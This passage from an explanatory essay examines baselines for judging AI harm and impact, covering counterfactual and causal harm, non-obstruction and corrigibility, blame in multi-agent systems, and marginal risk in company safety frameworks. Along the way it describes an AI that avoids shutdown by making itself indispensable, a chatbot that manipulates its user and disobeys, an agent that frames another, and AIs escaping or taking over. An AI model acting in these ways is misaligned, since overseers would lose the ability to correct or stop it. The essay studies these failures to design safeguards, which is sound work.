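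These methods can permit a rescue that people have already thought of. The penalty for the demolition stays as low as before, because the baseline makes it low.

### A hospital that cannot go back

Sometimes the world without the AI is dangerous because people have come to rely on the AI. Suppose nurses in a hospital check every prescription by hand, and three patients a month suffer a serious dosing error. The hospital buys an AI to do this instead. Five years later, nobody on the wards knows how to check prescriptions by hand. The AI now lets ten serious errors through each month, but if someone switched it off tonight, there would be fifty a month.

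Switching the AI off tonight would lead to forty more errors a month. But if it had never been deployed, there would be seven fewer errors a month than there are now, assuming the nurses had carried on as before. The first figure would be large even if the AI had never been better than the nurses, because it grew as the nurses lost their skills.

Both comparisons are useful. The hospital should not switch the AI off tonight, because its current patients would suffer. But the forty prevented errors are no reason to praise the decision to buy the AI or to pay the supplier more. And if the AI's own goal were to make the hospital better off than it would be without the AI, the AI would gain by discouraging the hospital from training anyone.

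Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, treat this as a loophole in attempts to keep people in charge of an AI. An AI that obeys every order to shut down can still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, because nobody will give the order. To close the loophole, they require an AI to be "cautious", which they define as

E(U | the AI is shut down) ≥ 0

Here U measures how well things go for the human, E is its expected value, and zero is a neutral level that someone has to choose. If the hospital sets zero at three errors a month, its AI fails because shutting it down would lead to fifty. For the AI to pass, the hospital would need enough nurses who still practise checking doses, or some other way to do the work.

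Dependence alone does not break the rule. Hospitals depend on electricity, but they keep generators for when it fails. How demanding the rule is depends partly on what "shut down" means. Carey and Everitt point out that abruptly switching off a system in charge of an electricity network may be dangerous, and say that a system should ideally hand control back to people responsibly as it stops. A hospital AI might satisfy the rule if it had six months to retrain the nurses before it stopped, but it would not if it could only stop abruptly.

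### Counting harm instead of change

A penalty on change charges the AI for repairing the dam because it takes no account of whether people are better or worse off. Counterfactual harm, the measure introduced earlier with two drugs, does. Richens and colleagues define the harm done by an action a, in circumstances x and with outcome y, as

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

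The symbol ā stands for a default action, used as the baseline. Y_ā is the outcome that the default action would have produced in this same case, and the sum runs over all its possible values y*. U is how good the result is for the person affected. The maximum with zero means that only alternatives in which the person would have done better add to the harm. A mirror-image formula gives the benefit.

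Of 100 patients from the earlier example, 50 would recover untreated. We score recovery as 1 and death as 0, and the default is no treatment.

| | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover | 80 | 80 |
| Patients saved by the treatment | 30 | 40 |
| Patients killed by the treatment | 0 | 10 |
| Expected benefit per patient | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Expected harm per patient | 0 | 0.1 |

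Of the 20 patients who die after the second treatment, half would have recovered without it, so h is 0.5 for each of them. The expected harm per patient is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

Richens and colleagues proved that benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. Here the gain is 0.3 for both treatments, so an AI that only maximizes expected utility has no reason to prefer the first. They therefore subtract the harm again from expected utility, multiplied by a weight λ. With λ at 1, the first treatment scores 0.8 and the second 0.7. An AI maximizing this score would accept one extra death caused by treatment only if it saved at least two more patients.

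A penalty on all change would rank the options differently. It would penalize the first treatment for 30 changed outcomes and the second for 50, but it would not penalize leaving all 100 patients untreated.

Richens and colleagues also compared harm aversion with ordinary caution about risk. In their example, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. An AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An AI that maximizes the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which would turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 one. An AI that penalizes variance never chooses the clever trade, whatever the size of the penalty, and it cancels the investment if the penalty is high enough.

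The default here is to leave the investment alone. The clever trade does no harm, because Alice gets $10 more whatever the market does. Multiplying the stake does harm whenever the market falls. An AI with enough aversion to harm (a λ above about 12, with these figures) makes the trade and leaves the stake unchanged. It doesn't hold itself responsible for the market's ordinary ups and downs, and it can still improve Alice's position.

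### Omissions and duties

The formula does not specify the default action, and the verdict can depend entirely on which default is chosen. If Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs, Bob is worse off than if she had given them, but most people would say that she has merely failed to benefit him. Richens and colleagues get this result by making "gives no clubs" the default. Suppose instead that Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid. She has a duty to hand the clubs over, so that becomes the default, and keeping them harms Bob, even though the clubs and Bob's wishes are the same as before.

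The same pattern appears in medicine. Suppose a doctor has a duty to give the 100 patients the first treatment but does nothing. Fifty patients die, and the treatment would have saved 30 of them, so the expected harm is 0.3 per patient. A passer-by with no duty of care who also does nothing causes no harm, because doing nothing was the passer-by's default.

A no-deployment baseline treats every AI like a passer-by who has no duty to help. A remote clinic that has never had a doctor might install an AI to recommend treatments. If the AI recommends nothing to anyone, the patients fare as they would have without it, so the measured harm is zero even though the AI has failed to do its job. The comparison would show a loss only if patients gave up other options, such as travelling to a city hospital, because they trusted the AI. To count the rest of the loss, the clinic has to use a baseline in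 which the AI does its job and recommends the standard treatment.

Someone then has to write down the AI's duties. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for this. They compare the choice to the one made in a drug trial, where researchers must also name the treatment they are comparing with. This answer is reasonable for a clinic with written guidelines, but less helpful to the designer of a general-purpose AI, who chose a broad baseline because the list of duties was too long to write.

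### Harm that would have happened anyway

Counterfactual harm assigns no penalty to repairing the dam, but it also assigns only a small penalty to blowing it up. The city had only a 10% chance of surviving, so blowing up the dam lowers that chance by just 10 percentage points. Philosophers call this problem pre-emption, in which one cause produces a bad outcome before another that was already under way could do so.

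*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a case in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive. The heart attack therefore didn't make him any worse off than he would have been without it, but it seems absurd to say that it didn't harm him. A similar problem arises if a military drone bombs a refugee camp shortly before rebels would have killed everyone there.

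They replace the usual test, "Would the outcome have been different without this event?", with a more elaborate one. Keep some facts as they actually were, remove the event, and then see whether the outcome changes. The cannonball did not in fact kill Batman, since he was already dead. Keep that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, and Batman lives. The heart attack was therefore a cause of his death. On their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

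- The person's outcome is worse than a default level of well-being.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The demolition now counts as a full harm. The AI had already destroyed the dam, so it did not burst by itself. If we hold that fact fixed, the city would have survived if the AI had left the dam alone.

The default here is a level of well-being, not an action, and it can depend on custom as well as formal duty. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a diner who leaves no tip. This harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and the default includes one, but not in much of Europe, where the default does not include a tip.

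They add a third condition for "strict harm", that the alternative would not in fact have led to something worse. Suppose a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring its passenger, Bob. Doing nothing would have injured him more severely. If being uninjured is the default, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and its manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

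Bob objects that the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered around the obstacle. If the model includes that option and Bob is right about his driving, hitting the fence is a strict harm. The definition makes clear that the dispute is about which alternatives the manufacturer should have given the car. It doesn't settle who is right, but a regulator could investigate that.

Beckers and colleagues criticize counterfactual harm for missing some harms. If a doctor prescribes the standard drug and the patient has a rare, severe reaction, the measured harm is zero, because the prescription is being compared with itself as the default action. Richens and colleagues reply that this zero is trivial, and that finding out whether the drug hurt the patient requires a comparison with no treatment. The reply works, but it means that one prescription needs two baselines: clinical guidelines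 to judge whether the doctor neglected a duty, and no treatment to judge whether the drug did damage. An AI that injures someone while following its approved instructions also needs to be judged against two baselines.

Richens and colleagues object in turn that the causal definition finds harm where there is none. In their example, a soldier is drowning and an officer could swim out to help. One enemy sharpshooter will fire if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will fire if he doesn't. The officer stays put, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded. The causal definition therefore counts the officer's decision as a cause of the death and as a harm, although the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

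They conclude that causing a bad outcome is necessary for harm but not sufficient. An AI that instead counted every omission that causes a bad outcome as a harm would have a reason to intervene almost everywhere, which low-impact designs were supposed to prevent.

They make a related complaint about *Quantifying Harm* (2022), a companion paper that extends the causal definition to amounts of harm. By their reading, it compares an action with the best alternative available for each patient. If reactions to the two drugs are independent, the second treatment would have cured about 16 of the 20 patients in the table who die after the first. By that comparison, the first treatment would count as harming those 16, although it left nobody worse off than they would have been without treatment.

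Their own solution to pre-emption is to choose which causal routes count. Suppose Alice robs Bob moments before Eve would have. To find the direct harm, they ignore the effect of Alice's theft on Eve, so the theft counts as harming Bob. But if Alice shoots Bob painlessly to save him from being tortured to death by Eve, they include the effect on Eve, because the point of the shot was to prevent the torture. The two cases can have the same causal diagram, so Beckers and colleagues object that the modeller can pick whichever route gives the desired answer.

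Richens and colleagues maintain that strict harm is essentially their own measure, apart from the default level and the use of the worst case over all alternatives. That is true when the alternative would have been better, but not when the outcomes tie. Batman's heart attack, for example, is a strict harm but leaves him no worse off. Demolishing a doomed dam is also a tie, so a designer who wants to forbid it needs either the causal test or a carefully chosen route, and has to accept some false alarms or some discretion.

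### What people are still able to do

All these measures of harm require a utility function for the person affected. In 2020, Alexander Turner proposed a test called non-obstruction, which asks whether switching the AI on leaves people less able to achieve any of a range of goals they might have. For every goal g in the range, it requires

V_g(AI on) ≥ V_g(AI off)

where V_g is how well people would do if they wanted g and pursued it as best they could. Suppose a town may want to use a piece of land for housing, farming or a nature reserve.

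| Goal | No AI | An AI that builds housing and can't be stopped | An AI that helps with planning and stops when told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 60 | 95 | 70 |
| Farming | 60 | 5 | 70 |
| Nature reserve | 60 | 5 | 65 |

If the town wants housing, the unstoppable AI does no harm and brings the larger benefit. It still fails Turner's test, because the town could no longer change its mind or correct the designers if they had misunderstood what the town wanted. The planning AI passes. The test has to exclude some goals, since running any AI obstructs the goal of never running one, and most people would want an AI to obstruct torture.

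Turner suggested that non-obstruction is an underlying reason to want corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or switch it off and doesn't manipulate them. Carey and Everitt turned this suggestion into a theorem about an AI that a person can order to shut down. They call the AI obedient if it always shuts down when told to, and the person vigilant if they give the order whenever letting the AI continue would be worse, in expectation, than stopping it.

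In their version, an AI is non-obstructive if it does at least as well as shutting down would, even if the person's values and behaviour change. They proved that, across all changes that leave the person vigilant, an AI is non-obstructive if and only if it is obedient and makes sure the person is vigilant. If it would ever disobey, one can describe a person for whom that disobedience is disastrous.

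An AI that correctly guesses what people want can still fail. In one example, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user tells it, so it stops exactly when the user would truly want it to. The outcome is good for this user, but the same behavior has a value of −1 for a user who simply wants the chatbot to obey, compared with 0 for shutting down.

In the hospital example, the result depends on when the comparison starts. Compared with a shutdown tonight, the AI obstructs nobody who wants patients to get the right doses, because it lets through ten errors a month and the hospital would let through fifty without it. This is why Carey and Everitt add caution as a separate requirement. Turner's comparison starts when the AI was switched on, when the hospital still had nurses who let through only three errors, so the AI fails. But if the AI let through only two,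 it could pass for the goal of correct doses even though the hospital could no longer manage without it.

Non-obstruction also has the problem shown in the dam example. If a coming disaster would keep people from achieving any of their goals without the AI, then an AI that destroys everything counts as non-obstructive.

The test can also be too strict. Suppose the planning AI proposes a land survey that would delay all building by a month. It would lower the town's prospects for housing from 60 to 59 and raise those for a nature reserve from 60 to 90. A town that hasn't decided what it wants would probably accept, but the rule forbids any loss. Allowing losses of up to 2% would permit the survey. Someone would have to choose that margin and decide how competently the town would pursue each goal. An AI that overestimated the town's competence might leave it with options that only a much better-run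 town could use.

Part of this programme now has working methods. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 paper, describes a way to build goals that lead an AI to accept correction. The method scores each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the AI had rejected all updates, so the AI gains nothing by resisting them. In tests on navigation puzzles and on language models that write code, systems with these goals accepted shutdown and changes to their goals, and still performed well when no change came.

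This helps with obedience. Vigilance and caution are harder, because Carey and Everitt define both in terms of the person's true utility function, and a designer who knew that function could simply tell the AI to maximize it. They suggest approximating caution by favouring actions with small or reversible effects, which doesn't require exact knowledge of human values. One method they name is attainable utility, one of the impact penalties tested in the gridworlds. An impact penalty could then help keep shutdown safe, but its designer would still have to choose a baseline.

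## Several AIs, each compared with its own absence

A baseline for one AI has to specify what other AIs are doing. The usual choice is to remove one system and leave the rest running. If two AIs contribute to the same harm, their separately measured effects may add up to zero or to twice the harm.

### Two plants on one river

Suppose two AIs each run a chemical plant on the same river. One night both plants release waste, and 100 fish die. Either release might have killed all the fish by itself, or the two chemicals might be harmless alone but form a poison when they mix.

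| | Either release is enough | Both releases are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fish killed with both AIs running | 100 | 100 |
| Fish killed with only one AI running | 100 | 0 |
| Fish killed with neither running | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of each AI, with the other left on | 0 | 100 |
| Sum of the two separate effects | 0 | 200 |
| Effect of removing both AIs together | 100 | 100 |

If either release alone is enough to cause the harm, neither AI made a difference by this measure, and an impact penalty based on each AI's own absence would be zero for both. Philosophers call such a harm overdetermined. The case resembles the pre-emption in the dam example, except that here both causes take effect.

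If it takes both releases to kill the fish, each AI's measured effect is the whole harm, or 100 dead fish. Each figure is correct, because the fish would have lived with that AI switched off. But a court couldn't use the two figures to divide the damages, because they add up to 200 dead fish when only 100 died.

Removing both AIs gives the right total in either case, but it doesn't show how much of the harm to assign to each.

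With more AIs, the absence of any one of them can matter even less. Graber (2026), in *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety*, analysed a July 2026 incident in which 684 AI agents attacked another company's systems. About a dozen agents made the discoveries that the others relied on, so removing any one of the hundreds of followers would probably have changed very little.

### Dividing the harm

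The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides a joint result among the participants. Imagine switching the AIs on one at a time and recording how much harm each one adds when it joins. An AI's share is the average of these amounts over every possible order. With two AIs, the first one's share is

½ × [H(1) − H(none)] + ½ × [H(1 and 2) − H(2)]

where H is the harm with only the listed AIs running. If either release is enough, this is ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50. If both are needed, it is ½ × 0 + ½ × 100 = 50. Each AI's share is 50 in both cases.

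The shares always add up to H(all) − H(none), so calculating them requires an estimate of the world with none of the AIs. Suppose 40 of the 100 fish would have died that night with neither release. If either release alone is enough to kill all 100, the shares fall to 30 each. An investigator who knew only what happens when one plant shuts down couldn't calculate these shares.

*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this kind of joint baseline to trace extreme events in simulations, but it replaces every action with one that experts consider safe instead of removing the agents. Calculating each agent's share also requires the worlds in which only some of the agents are absent. N agents have 2^N possible combinations, more than a million for 20 agents, so *MACIE* (2025) estimates the shares from a random sample.

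Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, restated a classic proof that only the Shapley value meets three conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable agents get equal shares, and an agent's share never falls when its contributions to every possible group stay the same or rise. They measured blame against the best the group could have done, a higher standard than what would have happened without the agents. They also found that an agent can receive more blame under the Shapley value after it improves its behaviour.

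A fair way to divide a loss can therefore be a poor penalty. Suppose each AI saves its plant some money by releasing waste, and a dead fish counts as a loss of 1. The table shows what each AI gains by releasing waste rather than stopping, if the other AI is also releasing waste.

| | Best overall outcome | Gain if charged for its own-absence effect | Gain if charged its Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
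| Both needed, saving of 60 each | One AI stops | 60 − 100 = −40 | 60 − 50 = 10 |
| Either enough, saving of 30 each | Both stop | 30 − 0 = 30 | 30 − 50 = −20 |

When both releases are needed to kill the fish, the own-absence charge gives an AI a reason to stop, which saves all the fish. The Shapley charge is too small to make either AI stop. When either release is enough to kill the fish, the Shapley charge makes one AI stop, and the other is then charged for all 100 fish and stops too. Under the own-absence charge, both keep polluting, because neither can save any fish by stopping alone.

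*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes agents that weigh their expected reward against a Shapley-based share of responsibility, and shows how to calculate which strategies they would settle on. Whether this would help in the river example depends on the chemistry.

### Finding who was responsible

Legal liability usually requires a "but-for" cause, something without which the injury would not have happened. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes that such a cause is hard to establish when many people and systems contribute to an AI product. When either plant's release would have been enough to cause the injury, neither plant's AI is a but-for cause.

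Tort law has another test for such cases, NESS, which something passes if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of causes. Each release passes because it was sufficient by itself. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) presents a system that applies similar reasoning to groups of AI agents and robots. The system keeps a tamper-evident record of the commands they exchange, then replays the incident with some commands removed.

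In simple cases, an agent's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the smallest number of causes, including its own, that must be removed together to prevent the harm. If either release alone is enough to cause the harm, both must be removed to prevent it, so each AI's degree is ½. If the harm requires both releases, removing one prevents it, so each AI's degree is 1. These degrees don't have to add up to 1, because they measure how close each agent came to being decisive, not its share of a fixed total.

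Du and Chen also found a way for one agent to frame another. A malicious agent can follow the rule "do damage if the other agent sends its usual message, and otherwise behave". The damage would not have happened without the innocent agent, so a comparison with that agent's absence assigns it full responsibility. Under Audita, an agent is therefore culpable only if it also broke a duty registered in advance. This protects agents that follow the rules, but it requires someone to write those rules beforehand.

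In tests on teams of language models solving maths problems, Audita assigned responsibility with about a third of the error of a standard method, in which a language model judges who was at fault. Its exact replays require fixed model weights, repeatable software and a record of every message the agents sent each other. If two plants affected each other only through the river, their messages would not show it.

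### A reward for making a difference

Engineers have used an agent's absence for another purpose, which is to train many agents to work towards a shared goal. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) proposed a reward called the Wonderful Life Utility. The name refers to Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what his town would have been like if he had never been born. The formula is

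reward for agent i = G(z) − G(z with agent i's part replaced by a fixed value)

where z is a record of what all the agents did, and G scores it against the shared goal. If the fixed value represents doing nothing, the reward is roughly the difference the agent made by existing. Rewards of this form are now usually called difference rewards.

Wolpert and Tumer's *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (posted in 2011) gives an example in which two routers each send one packet of data. Each can use a private link, which costs 2, or a shared link, which costs 1 in total for one packet and 8 for two. A router that expects to have the shared link to itself prefers it, but if both choose it, the total cost is 8. The total cost is lowest, at 3, when one packet takes the shared link and the other takes a private link.

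Suppose the first router uses the shared link. With a difference reward, the second router loses 7 if it also uses the shared link, because the total cost rises from 1 to 8. It loses only 2 on its private link, so it chooses that. If both used the shared link, each would lose 7, and the sum of 14 would exceed the actual cost of 8, just as the separate effects add up to more than the harm when both releases are needed to cause it. This doesn't matter here, because the rewards aren't being used to divide the total cost between the routers.

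The general proof is that the agent's choices can't affect the subtracted term, so any change in its behaviour changes its reward by exactly as much as it changes G. Rewarding every agent with G itself would align them equally well. But in a large network, one router's contribution is hard to detect among everyone else's, and the subtraction removes much of the noise from the other routers.

In simulated networks, the average cost of sending a packet was up to 32% higher when routers followed the usual shortest-path rule than when they learned from estimated difference rewards. The learning routers also almost always avoided Braess' paradox, in which adding a link makes a network slower. In a road version of the paradox, six drivers each face a cost of 83. After a connecting road opens and they all choose their best route, each faces a cost of 92.

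To calculate the reward, Wolpert and Tumer set the router's part of the record to zero, along with anything they estimated it had affected. They left everything else as it was, even if no real network could have produced that history. They did this instead of simulating a network that had never had the router, and considered it a great strength that nobody has to predict how the other routers would have reacted.

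Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, found that replacing an agent's action with an average of its possible actions almost always worked better than removing the agent. That is reasonable for a training signal, where any fixed value keeps the agent aligned with G, but an investigator trying to find out what an agent caused can't choose the replacement so freely.

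A difference reward also has the opposite aim from an impact penalty. It encourages an agent to make as large a difference as possible to G, and it ignores everything the designers leave out of G. If G measures only delivery speed, a router that speeds up the network by diverting a hospital's electricity gets a high reward. An impact penalty might discourage this, because it covers changes that nobody listed.

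Designers can include side effects in the shared score if they know what to look for. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) studies robots that cause no trouble alone but do so together, for example by blocking a corridor with large shelves. In its simulations, the harm levels off as more robots arrive. If the harm from n robots is ln(n + 1), removing one of 11 robots lowers it from 2.48 to 2.40. The effects of removing each of the 11 robots separately add up to less than 40% of the joint harm.

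Their method instead estimates how much each robot could have reduced the harm by changing something relevant, such as the size of its shelf, then scales these estimates so they add up to the joint penalty. In a test, two real robots were in harmful states 40.33% of the time with no side-effect training, 38.86% with a version of the difference reward, and 10.33% with this method. But the method needs a central monitor, and the side effects to penalise must be known in advance.

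A survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), names two methods that apply the same idea to language-model agents. One of them, from *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), takes a team's score and subtracts the score it would get without one of its members. It can't do this for the member that writes the final answer, because without that member there would be no answer to score.

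*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) showed that deleting a member also changes what the others read, so the result measures the value of the member's presence, not of the particular message it sent. Running the comparison more times doesn't remove this error. Chen and colleagues instead replace a single message with an alternative and rerun the rest of the conversation, which is closer to a stepwise baseline. With only four reruns per alternative, their rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with a more thorough reference, compared with 0.29 for a model trained to predict each message's value. As with Audita, an exact rerun requires a record of everything that affects what happens next.

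### Alice, Bob and the asteroid

Armstrong and Levinstein's asteroid design relies on a case where both AIs, Alice and Bob, are needed, because each supplies one of the laser's coordinates.

| | Bob off | Bob on |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice off** | The laser misses | The laser misses |
| **Alice on** | The laser misses | The laser hits |

Switching Alice on saves the Earth if Bob is on and changes almost nothing if Bob is off. The Shapley value would average these two effects, but Armstrong and Levinstein have each AI count only its effect when the other is off. Each AI's task score also depends only on worlds where the other is off, and it still earns credit in those worlds for giving the correct coordinate.

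Alice can be almost certain that Bob is running, because that certainty doesn't change which worlds Alice's goals cover. If each AI has one chance in a thousand of failing to start, both will run about 99.8% of the time. The penalty still deters Alice from escaping or taking over industry, since either would change the world even if Bob were off.

This method does not deter a harm that needs both AIs. Suppose the laser's path to the asteroid passes through a space station. If either AI is off, the laser points elsewhere and the crew survive, so neither AI's penalty includes their deaths. The designers therefore have to be sure that the two answers together have no important effect other than the rescue.

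Checking each AI separately can't provide this assurance. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents may be able to reach a forbidden outcome together even if neither can reach it alone. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a similar argument. As an analogy, suppose there are several locks and keys, and each key is dangerous only with its own lock. Every key is safe with some other lock, and every lock with some other key. A test that approves every member of a safe pair must therefore approve all the keys and locks, including those that are dangerous together.

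The design breaks down for robots that can see each other. If Alice's camera shows Bob at work, Alice has to rule out the obvious explanation, that Bob is there, and assume something strange instead, perhaps that the camera is faulty or that someone is impersonating Bob. Even an explanation with odds of a billion to one can then become the best available. Armstrong and Levinstein expected the robots' behaviour to become undefined. For instance, Alice might drive straight through the spot where Bob is standing.

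Armstrong and Levinstein considered letting each AI learn general rules, such as "don't take over the world", from the worlds in which the other is off, and then build a new agent that follows these rules everywhere. The new agent could safely notice the other AI. But the rules might include making the laser miss, since the laser misses in all the worlds they came from. Armstrong and Levinstein thought designers could prevent this by making an exception for a successful deflection.

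Armstrong and Levinstein found a different problem harder to solve. The rule "if the other AI is off, nothing happens; if it is on, a nuclear war starts" is perfectly low impact in every world where the other AI is off. The rule looks artificial, but they knew of no easy way to exclude all such rules. They compared the problem with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green for things examined before a certain date and blue for everything else. Until that date, every green emerald anyone examines is also grue, so the evidence fits both descriptions equally well.

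### When low impacts add up

Many AIs may each have a low impact and still change the world a great deal together. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) gives the example of agents that would never spread misinformation on their own but amplify a false belief by passing it among themselves. Armstrong and Levinstein listed this combined impact as a known problem and suggested making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others.

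If indifference works as it does for Alice and Bob, each AI judges its impact as if the others were off. The table compares this with the other options. One example is a lake where 1,000 AI-run plants each release a little warm water. The lake suffers a harm of 100 if at least 500 plants do so.

| | One AI's effect, others on | One AI's effect, others off | Effect of all the AIs together |
|---|---|---|---|
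| Two AIs, either enough | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Two AIs, both needed | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,000 AIs, 500 needed | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Indifference solves the problem when either of two AIs could cause the harm alone, because each must then count all of it. It fails when both AIs are needed, which is why it allows the laser to hit the asteroid. It doesn't help with the lake, because the other 999 plants would still do the damage if one were removed, and one plant alone is far from enough to cause it.

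Armstrong and Levinstein called indifference a patch and warned that people stop patching an idea when they can't think of any more problems, which may be before the idea is safe.

Only the joint comparison detects the harm to the lake, but using it as a penalty is dangerous. If each AI is penalised for the whole difference between the actual lake and the lake as it would be without any of the AIs, an AI can lower its own penalty by shutting down other people's plants, which interferes with the other AIs.

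A Shapley share creates a different bad incentive. If any one plant's waste is enough to kill 100 fish, two polluting plants have shares of 50 each, but ten have shares of only 10. An AI that was already polluting could reduce its penalty by persuading eight more plants to pollute.

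## Competitors, and how much risk a new model adds

To estimate the marginal risk of a new model, a company compares the world in which it releases the model with the world in which it holds the model back:

marginal risk = risk if the company releases the model − risk if it doesn't

Measuring how much risk a new model adds is a no-deployment comparison. Absolute risk is all the danger in the world with the model. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out that absolute risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. Finding out whether a model makes a dangerous task easier is simpler, and controlled trials can estimate part of that difference.

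The company still has to decide which other AI systems exist in the world without its model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Chen and Alaga, 2025) describes two choices. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, for example one with only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available. Chen and Alaga reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline applied.

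The choice can change the answer a great deal. Suppose these are the chances of a major biological attack in one year.

| World | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| 2023 technology only | 1.0% |
| 2023 technology and the new model | 1.7% |
| All the models already available | 1.8% |
| All the models already available and the new model | 1.9% |

The new model adds 0.7 percentage points of risk relative to a pre-AI baseline and 0.1 relative to a post-AI baseline. Both figures are correct. The company needs the smaller one to know how much it would reduce the risk by holding this model back, and a government needs the larger one to know whether models with these abilities are dangerous. Neither figure shows that the risk has almost doubled since 2023.

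### Ten small increases

A post-AI baseline changes with each release, because the released model becomes part of the world with which the next one is compared. Similarly, a stepwise baseline includes everything an AI has already done. If every developer follows the rule that a new model may raise the existing risk by at most 10%, and each model uses the whole allowance, the increases compound.

| Release | Risk afterwards | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the original level |
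|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00% | – | – |
| 1st | 1.10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2nd | 1.21% | 10% | 21% |
| 5th | 1.61% | 10% | 61% |
| 10th | 2.59% | 10% | 159% |

All ten models pass the test, but together they multiply the risk by about 2.6. If the developers had measured total risk against the original world, the second release would have failed. Five companies could produce this result with two releases each, and each could truthfully report that neither of its releases raised the risk by more than 10%. Chen and Alaga warn of this outcome, in which every model looks safe on its own while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

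A fixed baseline has a different weakness. If a new model is safer than the one most people use and would draw users away from it, releasing it would lower the total risk. But the model might still look too dangerous to release when compared with 2023 technology alone. Chen and Alaga therefore recommend that developers say which baseline they use and disclose more about what drives the risk. They also want developers to be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

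European transport regulation has a principle that stops small increases in risk from accumulating. Under *globalement au moins aussi bon* (French for roughly "at least as good overall"), a new rail system, for example, must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The baseline moves here too, but the permitted increase is zero, so ten new signalling systems in a row would leave passengers at least as safe as before.

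The principle suits railways because a new system usually replaces an old one, whereas a new AI model usually joins the models already in use. If ten chatbots are equally safe and each attracts its own million users, they will cause about ten times as many accidents as the first did alone. To prevent that, a regulator would have to apply the principle to all the systems in use together. The principle also uses the existing level of danger as its baseline, so it helps only if that level is tolerable.

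### When the baseline is a rival

Some AI companies also compare their models with particular competitors' models. They describe this in their safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the protections they will apply. Thirteen organisations had published a framework by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks referred to rivals' models, directly or by implication.

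| Company | What its framework provided in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its required protections if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its protections if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | It might adjust a model's security if public models with similar abilities had weaker security |
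| Meta | It treated a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It considered what a model added to existing tools, including models anyone could download |
| Amazon | It considered what a model added to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

OpenAI attached the most detailed conditions. It would have to confirm the situation rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It also promised to keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's and to share information showing this. By contrast, Google DeepMind in September 2025 deleted a broader sentence that made its adoption of some protections depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

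Meta's criterion is a but-for test, so it fails in the same way that such tests fail in the example of the two chemical plants. If two models can each enable the same attack, neither counts as critical. Once one developer has released such a model, the criterion no longer restrains anyone else. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applied the criterion in practice.

This way of using a baseline is unusual outside AI. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. The closest parallel they found is research on dangerous viruses, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several already study the same virus. But those laboratories work under strict government oversight. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies make such comparisons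 with openly available models when deciding how to protect a model from theft. It is less clear whether they may do the same for other safety measures.

### What the company would have to know

Anthropic and OpenAI defended their clauses with the same basic argument. Once a rival's poorly protected model is available, they reasoned, strict protections on their own models can do less to reduce the total risk. To rely on this, a company has to establish three facts:

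- The rival's model really has the dangerous ability.
- The rival's protections really are weaker.
- Lowering its own protections would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

Companies have trouble determining what even their own models can do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections because it was unsure whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A company assessing a rival's model may have only public documents, which can be incomplete, rely on different tests or exaggerate the model's abilities.

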